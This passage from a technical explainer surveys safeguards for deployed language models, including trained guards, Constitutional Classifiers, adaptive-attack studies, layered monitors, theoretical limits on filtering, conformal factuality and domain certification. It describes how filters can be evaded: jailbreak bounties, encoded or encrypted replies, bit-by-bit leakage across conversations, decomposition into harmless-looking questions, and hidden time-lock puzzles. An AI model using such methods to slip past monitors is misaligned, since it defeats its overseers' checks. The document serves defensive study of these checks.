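Part of the trained guard's advantage comes from blocking more readily. The guards built on Qwen3-14B had five possible responses, from letting a call pass to blocking it, and only blocking stopped the call. With the fused prompt, the untrained version already flagged 96.7% of in-domain violating calls for verification or something stricter, compared with 96.8% after training, but it often chose verification where a block was necessary. When the researchers counted all of these flags as blocks, the trained version still had fewer violations and fewer false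 blocks, so training did more than make the guard quicker to block.

Each template also came with a program that could check compliance, which the researchers used to help build the dataset. A gate running these programs could therefore have enforced the policies exactly, given the necessary data. Shang and colleagues intend their guard for policies that nobody has translated into code, and they did not compare it with such a gate.

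False blocks also accumulate over long tasks. In a separate test on recorded runs with about 15 calls each, the trained guard blocked something in two-thirds of the compliant runs. If errors were independent, a false-block rate of 7% per call would produce this result. With only 18 compliant runs, the exact figure is unreliable, but developers should measure false blocks per task as well as per call.

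### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the best-documented monitors on a commercial model, target information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates examples of each kind, other programs vary them through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques, and the classifiers learn from the results. To cover a new threat, the developer changes the list and generates new examples.

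The first system, which Sharma and colleagues describe, had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. At every token, the output classifier estimated how likely the complete reply was to be harmful, and the software stopped the stream if the estimate crossed a set threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and estimates that 183 actively took part, spending about 4,700 hours in total. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. The company was mainly concerned about universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on most questions in a field. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

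The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but the people who had attacked the prototype did not target this version. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty on the first generation of classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

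Cunningham and colleagues developed the successor in stages. They first replaced the input classifier with an "exchange" classifier that reads the reply together with the request, which makes code words harder to use. The exchange classifier was more robust but used 50% more compute than the original pair of classifiers. They then added a first stage that needs little compute, screens all traffic, and passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, and the second combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier.

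| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious breaches found | Attempts by testers | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A breach counted as serious if one method got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The savings are large, as Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1% of what the model itself uses. The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges.

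The evidence that the final system is more robust is weaker. One breach in 198,000 attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the 0.019 measured for the first row. The testers spent more than 1,700 hours and found no universal jailbreak. They had also found none for the two-stage system without a probe, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

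Getting around a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguising techniques to a test of difficult science questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find techniques that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic's more recent experience with Fable 5 fits this pattern. Within days of the model's release in June 2026, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic says the method gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also wrongly blocks more ordinary coding requests. By the end of that month, it had no reports of a universal jailbreak for Fable 5,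 but it considers full robustness "probably impossible". Anthropic has since proposed a five-level scale for jailbreak severity, based on what an attacker gains and how easily others could find and use the method.

### Tests against attackers who adapt

The number of hours that testers spend without success helps show how much effort an attack takes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether a well-equipped attacker could break a defence at all. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, ranging from special prompts to training on known attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate was above 90% for most of the defences.

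Adaptive attacks made just as large a difference against individual defences. Two defences that rely on prompting let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a fixed test set but more than 95% of adaptive attacks. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants, whose attacks succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

These rates don't predict how often an ordinary customer would succeed. The attackers had a lot of computing power and, in some settings, full access to the model's weights. The researchers also chose not to study how much effort it took to break each defence. But the results leave little reason to trust a low attack success rate from a fixed test set.

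Testing a monitor on a fixed set of attacks measures its average performance against attacks written earlier, often for other systems, but an attacker can keep trying until something works. If a monitor blocks 990 of 1,000 recorded attacks, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts at the same 1% success rate has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. A real attacker can probably do better by starting from the ten attacks that worked or by noticing which changes avoid a block.

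How much an occasional success matters depends on the harm. One misleading promise is enough to cause the shop trouble, but someone trying to make a weapon needs many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to argue that partial protection helps considerably in such cases. If a process has ten steps and an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. An attacker who can retry each step will do better.

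### Account limits and retraining

An account limit restricts how long an attacker can search. If the shop closes an account after five blocked messages, an attacker with a 1% chance per message has about a 5% chance of success before losing the account. With 60 accounts, the chance rises to 95%, so the limit is most useful when new accounts are expensive or require proof of identity. The limit also makes false blocks more harmful, because some honest customers will lose their accounts.

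Patterns across many messages can reveal misuse that no single message does. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a service that looks for such patterns while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. Its findings can lead to an investigation or a closed account, but the service can't take back replies the model has already sent.

Anthropic also has Claude assess each conversation after replying. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) reports that this method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. It takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation, and it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. The percentages measure agreement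 with the stronger classifier, so they don't count harmful conversations that both miss.

Retraining protects against attack methods that the developer has already discovered. This can help a lot if testers find a method before criminals do, but results for one method are weak evidence about the next. Shang and colleagues tested a broader version by adding newly successful attack strategies to the guard's training. Compared with training on a fixed list of strategies, this lowered in-domain violations from 10.8% to 8.2% and raised false blocks by 0.75 percentage points. The out-of-domain improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The test attacks were fixed, so the study doesn't show how the guard would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

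### When layers fail together

Adding a second monitor can reduce misses or false blocks, depending on how the developer combines the verdicts. Suppose each of two monitors misses 5% of violations and falsely blocks 1% of permitted replies:

| Rule for blocking | Missed, if errors are independent | Falsely blocked, if errors are independent | Missed and falsely blocked, if errors coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
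| Either monitor can block | 0.25% | 1.99% | 5% and 1% |
| Both monitors must agree | 9.75% | 0.01% | 5% and 1% |

A cascade like Anthropic's resembles the second row, because the software blocks an exchange only after the first stage has escalated it. Anything the first stage misses gets through, however good the second stage is. Developers compensate by setting the first stage's threshold low, since a false alarm there only adds some computation.

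The benefit of layering safeguards depends on how often they miss the same threats. In PolicyGym, 14.8% of in-domain threats got past the agent with the policy in its prompt, and 8.2% got past the trained guard. If these failures were independent, about 1.2% of threats would get past both. The real figure could well be higher, since a request that misleads the agent about the facts may also mislead the guard.

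Monitors tend to share weaknesses if they come from similar models, learn from the same examples or read the same text. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two classifiers were more closely correlated than those of a classifier and a probe, although all had learned from largely the same data. Combining a classifier with the probe reduced successful attacks substantially, while combining the two classifiers helped only modestly. The team measured this on recorded attacks and chose the best weighting of the scores on the same test data, so the advantage may be smaller against someone trying to defeat both monitors at once.

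Layers can also fail together because one depends on another. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, tested a system that retrieves documents in one stage and uses them to check the reply in a later one. When they withheld the documents from the final check, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, although the check had not changed. In the shop, two monitors that compare replies with the same order record will both approve a false delivery date if the record is wrong.

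If a gate can check a rule, it is a better backup for a monitor than another monitor, because persuasive wording doesn't affect gates. But no gate can decide whether a reply is misleading, so for the rule against misleading replies, the shop can only add more monitors or have people check.

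## Why guarantees weaken for meaning, and which bounds remain

A better monitor would make fewer mistakes about misleading replies, but for some conditions on meaning, no program can avoid all mistakes. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues argue for such limits on three grounds: programs can't decide some properties, users may be able to decode harmful content from replies that look harmless, and harmless answers can add up to a harmful one. Their arguments are valid under assumptions that real systems often don't meet.

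### Predicting what a program will do

Suppose the shop lets its agent write scripts and wants a filter to block any script that would delete customer records. Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules out a perfect filter. If a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

To see why, take any program M and write this script:

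1. Run M in isolation, where it can't touch the records.
2. If M finishes, delete the records.

The script deletes the records if and only if M eventually finishes. A perfect filter could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) give a more general condition in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. If a model can produce every finite text, a filter can block all forbidden texts and pass all permitted ones if and only if a program can decide which texts are forbidden. If no program can decide this, any filter that blocks all forbidden texts must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

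Real models have a length cap, so they can produce only finitely many texts, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. This removes the impossibility, because a perfect filter could in principle be a table that lists the verdict for each text. Such a table isn't practical, though, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens, and each would need a correct verdict.

Changing what the filter has to decide is more practical. If scripts may run for only ten seconds, the shop can run each one on a copy of the records and see what it does. It can also refuse every script it can't prove harmless, or restrict the agent to a language simple enough for such proofs, as with the game spells. Or it can put a gate on the database's delete command instead of trying to predict from a script's text what the script will do. A gate doesn't help with misleading replies, because delivering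 the text is itself the violation.

The theorem also counts texts without regard to how often they occur, so it doesn't rule out a low average error. The shop could allow only replies on a long list of common ones that people have checked. This filter would block every forbidden reply, and it would rarely block a good one if the list covered nearly all of the agent's usual replies. Amer and colleagues recommend that requirements about meaning specify a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the expected attacker.

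### Outputs that only the recipient can decode

The argument from hidden decodings still holds when output length is capped. A user might ask a model to shift every letter of its answer three places along the alphabet, so that "refund" becomes "uhixqg". A filter for forbidden meaning may find none, but the user can easily reverse the shift.

Glukhov and colleagues assume that the model can carry out any such transformation, and that a text counts as forbidden whenever its recipient can decode it into a forbidden one. They conclude that a filter on outputs can permit only everything or nothing. In its simplest form, the proof runs as follows:

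1. Suppose the filter permits text a and forbids text b.
2. Let g be the rule that swaps a and b and leaves every other text unchanged.
3. A user tells the model to apply g to its answer. If the answer is b, the model outputs a, and the user turns it back into b.
4. The filter has no information about which decodings the user holds, so it must forbid a as well. This contradicts step 1.

The weakness is that g contains b, so a user who can write down the rule already has the forbidden text. The user learns at most that b was the model's answer. Few developers would count that as a serious violation, although it can matter if the secret is which of several known answers is true.

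This objection does not apply to short keys. The instruction "shift by three" is only three words long but can decode a text of any length. A 128-bit encryption key is also far shorter than a forbidden answer of 1,000 characters, so nearly all of the content would come from the model. Glukhov and colleagues describe how a user and a model could agree on a key through the Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which two parties derive a shared secret from messages that anyone can read. For this, the model would need to calculate reliably, for example by running code.

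A filter can refuse any text it can't judge. Shifted or encrypted text looks nothing like a normal customer service reply, so the shop would lose little by blocking it. A monitor that reads both the request and the reply can also refuse instructions to encode an answer. The proof doesn't cover such a monitor, because it applies only to filters that judge outputs alone.

The strictest version of this defence permits only approved templates with blank fields, such as "Your meeting is on [date]". Glukhov and colleagues point out that an encrypted answer would almost never match a template. But even two permitted replies can carry a message if the model cooperates. A user could ask for one bit of a forbidden text per conversation, with "approved" meaning 1 and "declined" meaning 0. At eight bits per character, 1,000 characters would take 8,000 conversations, so the shop would have many chances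 to notice and close the account.

### Harmless answers that add up

A user can also collect permitted pieces in separate conversations and combine them. In one of the paper's examples, the pieces are an e-mail asking someone to download a file, a function that records keystrokes and a function that sends a file to a server. Each piece has legitimate uses, but together they make spyware.

The shop could lose a secret in the same way. Suppose it holds orders above a secret limit for a fraud check. The limit is between $1 and $1,024, and the agent may tell customers whether an order of a given size would be held. Each answer can halve the range, so ten questions reveal the limit to the dollar. A filter that judges replies separately would pass all ten. A monitor that counts disclosures per customer could stop this, unless the customer spreads the questions over several accounts.

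The attack requires the user to know which pieces to ask for and how to combine them. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement can make the attack useless. For example, a model that can output every letter of the alphabet supplies the pieces of any forbidden text, but only someone who already has the text can put them in order. The risk therefore has to be assessed case by case.

In later work, the group measured how much a set of answers reveals. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, define the leakage of a forbidden answer as

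p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

where p₀ is the attacker's confidence in that answer before the conversations and p₁ is the confidence afterwards. The first factor gives more weight to knowledge the attacker can use. A rise from 10% to 90% counts 100 times as much as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, although both multiply the attacker's confidence by nine.

The experiments used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. A small attacking model split each question into harmless-looking parts, put them to a larger model and combined the answers. This method leaked more information than a standard jailbreak in all four comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in three. It also triggered the safety filter less often. The attacking models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and are now outdated, but the results show that the attack can work without the larger model giving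 any forbidden reply.

The paper also proposes a defence with a proven bound. If no single reply leaks more than ε on average, whatever the attacker believed beforehand, then k replies leak at most k × ε, plus a term for dependence between the replies. To keep each reply within ε, the system sometimes withholds its answer at random. It sends the real answer with probability

t = ε / (leakage of the most revealing reply)

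and a safe message otherwise. For example, suppose the most revealing reply would leak one bit, and the shop allows a total of one bit over ten questions. Ignoring dependence, ε is 0.1, so the agent may answer only one question in ten. Honest customers would also get answers only 10% of the time.

Glukhov and colleagues prove that any mechanism with such a bound limits usefulness when honest users want the same information as attackers. The bound is also hard to apply because it requires calculating the worst case over all prompts and all beliefs an attacker might hold, which nobody can do for a real model. The shop must also be able to count one person's questions across accounts.

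### Filters with limited computing power

Some conditions are decidable in principle but would take a filter too long to check. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under cryptographic assumptions that some models can't be made safe by any efficient prompt filter.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. Solving the classic version means starting with a number r and squaring it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n at each step. People who don't know the prime factors of n have no known shortcut. Real puzzles use enormous numbers, but in a small example with r = 2, n = 77 and t = 10, ten squarings give 16. The puzzle's creator knows that 77 is 7 × 11, and can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder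 is 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16, which takes only two squarings.

An attacker encrypts a forbidden request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in a prompt that reads normally. A language model usually uses random bits to choose among likely tokens. To write the prompt, the attacker uses the encrypted bits instead, for example choosing "parcel" for 0 and "package" for 1. The target model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

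Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for outputs. For every model, there is another model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The harmful outputs hide their messages in text that reads normally, so they also get past a filter that refuses unreadable text.

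These are existence results about specially constructed models. The target model has to search its prompts for puzzles and obey what it finds, which Ball and colleagues call contrived. In the output theorem, they also choose the standard of harm to fit the model. The theorems refute the claim that an external filter can make any model safe, but they don't show that filters fail on a particular model. They matter most when a developer doesn't trust the model's supplier, who could have built in such behaviour.

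The theorems also assume that the filter passes most innocent text and has no access to the model's internals. A shop that lets customers choose from a menu instead of writing freely leaves little room for a hidden puzzle. Rewording each message before it reaches the model might destroy the hidden bits, although Ball and colleagues prove that this can fail if the hidden message survives the rewording.

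### Conformal factuality

Since no filter can decide every question of meaning, a developer may settle for a proven limit on how often errors occur. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, get one by removing the claims in a reply that are most likely to be false. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model splits the reply into separate claims.
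2. A scoring function estimates how reliable each claim is. One that worked well generates five more replies to the same question and counts how many contain the claim.
3. The software removes every claim that scores below a threshold, and a language model merges the rest into a new reply.

The threshold comes from n calibration examples, which are questions and replies whose claims people have checked. For each example, the developer finds the safe threshold, meaning the lowest one at which, and above which, all remaining claims are true. If a reply contains two true claims with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and a false one with 0.4, its safe threshold is just above 0.4. The developer sorts the n safe thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the one at position

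⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉

where α is the permitted error level and the brackets mean rounding up.

With 99 examples and an error level of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the developer uses the 90th of the 99 ordered values. The safe threshold for a new question is unknown. If the new question is exchangeable with the examples, meaning that every ordering of the 100 questions is equally likely, its safe threshold is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The chosen threshold is high enough if that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. The probability that the new reply contains only true claims is therefore 90%, however good or bad the language model is, with an empty reply counted as correct. A poor scoring function doesn't break the guarantee, but it raises the threshold, which removes more true claims.

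Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets. For short biographies, the share of fully correct replies rose from between 25% and 30% to about 80%, but the method removed about half of the claims. For general questions, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the method removed a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, the share also rose by about 15 points, and the method removed about a tenth of the claims.

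The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set may give a lower rate. When Mohri and Hashimoto used 25 examples for calibration and 25 for testing, measured correctness varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. With 99 independent calibration examples, the true rate would have a standard deviation of about three points.

The guarantee also averages over questions. If nine in ten customers ask about delivery and always get correct replies, the shop meets its 90% target even if the rest ask about warranties and always get false ones. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) cites a proof that no method can guarantee exactly the same rate for every kind of question without assumptions about the data. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) improves reliability within groups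 by letting the threshold depend on features of the question. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the approach to multi-step reasoning, where a later step may depend on an earlier one.

Attackers can break the guarantee because they don't choose questions at random. In the warranty example, someone who asks only about warranties gets a false reply every time. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* describes a subtler attack, which exploits a model's tendency to go along with other people's opinions. The question stays the same, so a standard correction for changes in the mix of questions doesn't help.

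Ordinary changes can have the same effect. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), correctness sometimes fell below the target when the calibration claims came from GPT-4 and the test claims from Qwen3-4B. Some scoring functions still met the target, but they removed many more claims. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) finds that even with the same model and questions, changing the sampling temperature or numerical precision can invalidate the calibration. The shop would therefore have to recalibrate after such changes as well as after model updates.

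### Domain certification

A different kind of bound holds for every prompt, including an attacker's. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use it to keep a chatbot on topic. Their method, VALID, adds a second language model called the guide, which is usually much smaller and is trained only on texts from the permitted domain. The guide assigns a probability to each reply without receiving the user's prompt.

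Let L(y | **x**) be the main model's probability of writing reply y to prompt **x**, G(y) the guide's probability of the same reply, and N the number of tokens in y. The main model proposes a reply, and the software accepts it if

L(y | **x**) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)

where the developer chooses k. If the reply fails the test, the main model tries again, up to T times in total, and then the system declines to answer. The probability that the whole system outputs y is therefore at most

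2^(kN) × T × G(y)

On each attempt, the system outputs y only if the main model proposes it and y passes the test. y passes only if the main model's probability of y is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). Since there are at most T attempts, the probability that the system outputs y is at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y). This bound doesn't depend on the prompt, so no wording can raise it.

Suppose k = 6 and T = 1, and consider two replies of 20 tokens. If the guide gives each token of an on-topic reply a probability of 1/32, the bound is 2¹²⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ = 2²⁰. No probability exceeds 1, so the bound doesn't restrict this reply, which is what the shop wants. If the guide gives each token of an off-topic reply a probability of 1/1,024, the bound is 2¹²⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁸⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁵.

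Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. With k set to reject 10% of on-topic texts, at least 95% of the off-topic test texts had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. In the medical test, they also chose k so that no text in the off-topic set had a bound above a given limit:

| Limit for each off-topic test text | Score on a medical benchmark |
|---|---|
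| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

The limit of 10⁻⁵ required rejecting about 15% of on-topic texts. The main model was Llama 3 8B, and the guide had 184 million parameters.

The bound applies to one text at a time, but a developer usually cares about the chance of any off-topic reply. That chance is the sum of the probabilities of all off-topic texts, which can be large even if each one is tiny. If a 20-token message allowed 18 alternatives at each position, it would have more than 10²⁵ versions, and bounds of 8 × 10⁻²⁵ would add up to more than 1. The total over all off-topic 20-token replies would be guaranteed to stay below 1% only if the guide's own chance of writing any of them were below about 10⁻³⁸, which no amount of testing could establish. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compute the total, so they report the worst case in a finite test set.

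This also affects one of their examples. They suggest that a service with ten requests per second that can tolerate one off-topic response a year should aim for a limit of about 10⁻⁹. At roughly 315 million requests a year, that limit allows any single off-topic text to appear about 0.3 times a year. With 1,000 such texts, it allows up to about 315 appearances a year in total.

The guide does not receive the prompt, which makes the bound robust but also causes errors. It gives "Once a year" the same probability whether the question is about filing tax returns, where that is a good answer, or about showering, where it is a bad one. Small guides may also fail to distinguish a sentence from its opposite. VALID could make it very unlikely that the shop's agent recites a particular recipe, but it may not separate "We will refund you" from "We will not refund you", since both are on topic.

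### Translating answers into logic

Software can check whether an on-topic answer is right by comparing it with written rules. The developer first translates the rules into formal logic, and a language model then translates each claim in the answer into a logical statement. Finally, a program called a solver searches for contradictions between the statements and the rules.

Suppose the shop's rule is that card refunds arrive 3 to 10 days after approval, and the agent has just approved one. Let d be the number of days until the money arrives, so the rule is 3 ≤ d ≤ 10. For each claim, the solver tests whether the claim could be false under the rule, and whether it could be true:

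| Claim in the reply | In logic | Could be false | Could be true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It will arrive within ten days" | d ≤ 10 | No | Yes | Proved |
| "It will arrive tomorrow" | d = 1 | Yes | No | Refuted |
| "It will arrive within five days" | d ≤ 5 | Yes, if d = 8 | Yes, if d = 4 | Undecided |

A cautious shop would send only claims it has proved. Amer and colleagues note that a program can decide every statement in arithmetic with addition alone, but not in arithmetic that also includes multiplication. Simple rules about dates and sums of money are therefore decidable.

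Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells such a service, called Automated Reasoning checks. In an example on the AWS news blog, an airline customer at the airport asks whether they can correct a misspelled name on a ticket. The service checks the answer that customers may change names at any time and marks it as invalid under the airline's policy. According to the AWS user guide, a developer can then use the feedback to have the answer rewritten, or ask the user for clarification, and run the check again.

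AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promises a "verifiable proof" that a response is accurate, but the solver proves only that one logical statement follows from others. The response is accurate only if that statement matches the response, the formal rules match the company's policy, and the facts are true, none of which the solver can check. AWS warns in a post about financial services that automated reasoning can't handle ambiguous situations and isn't suitable for subjective decisions.

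In the refund example, "within ten days" might mean working days, while the rule counts calendar days. If the translation ignores the difference, the solver will prove a claim that misleads the customer. If the rules and facts are right, a false claim can pass only when the translation is wrong, so the chance of an undetected error is at most the translation's error rate. Developers have to estimate that rate from tests, as with any classifier. An attacker may also find wording that the translator consistently gets wrong.

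In translation to logic, correct syntax is easier to achieve than correct meaning. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) reports nearly perfect syntax with twelve models. It also improved accuracy of meaning by an average of 30% over the best earlier method, which must therefore have left many such errors. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) uses a neural network only to translate a sentence into an intermediate form. Fixed, structure-preserving rules then turn this form into temporal logic, but an error in the first step still carries through to the final formula.

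Translating each claim in two different ways can reveal some mistakes. *SymDiag* (2026), which checks reasoning step by step, compares two translations and flags steps where they conflict. This helps separate faulty reasoning from faulty translation, but two translations can agree and still be wrong.

Tool calls avoid much of the problem because they have named fields. AWS Greenlight applies automated reasoning to an agent's tool calls and blocks those that violate company policy (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). As with any gate, someone still has to translate the written policy correctly.

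### The rule against misleading replies

The shop can't prove that a reply won't mislead a customer, but it can divide the rule into parts and use a suitable check for each:

| Part of the rule | Possible check | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts, dates and order status | Ordinary code copies them from the order record into a template | They match the record exactly |
| Statements about the shop's policy | Translation into logic and a solver | Exact proof, with an estimated rate of translation errors |
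| Other factual claims | Removal of claims below a calibrated score | A limit on the average error rate for similar questions |
| Advice unrelated to the shop | Domain certification | A bound for each given text, whatever the prompt |
| Omissions, emphasis and tone | A learned monitor or a person | An estimated error rate |

Templates give the strongest assurance. For a refund, the shop could send "We approved a refund of [amount] on [date]. Card refunds take 3 to 10 days." Code fills in the fields, so the language model can't invent a figure or promise an earlier date. The trusted base includes the order record, the code and whoever wrote the template. The agent must still choose the right template and avoid adding free text that contradicts it. Customers with unusual problems will find such replies unhelpful, so the shop might use templates only for messages about money.

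Omissions are harder to check because every statement in a misleading reply can be true. Suppose the shop accepts returns within 30 days but doesn't take back opened headphones. A customer mentions having opened the box, and the agent replies, "You can return items within 30 days." That sentence would pass a check against the general rule. Conformal filtering could cause this kind of omission by removing an accurate sentence about opened headphones because its score was too low.

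The shop can prevent some omissions by treating a rule and its exceptions as one unit. A single template could contain both the 30-day limit and the exception for opened headphones, and the filter could keep or remove them together. This works for exceptions the shop has thought of. For the rest, someone has to judge how the particular customer will understand the reply.
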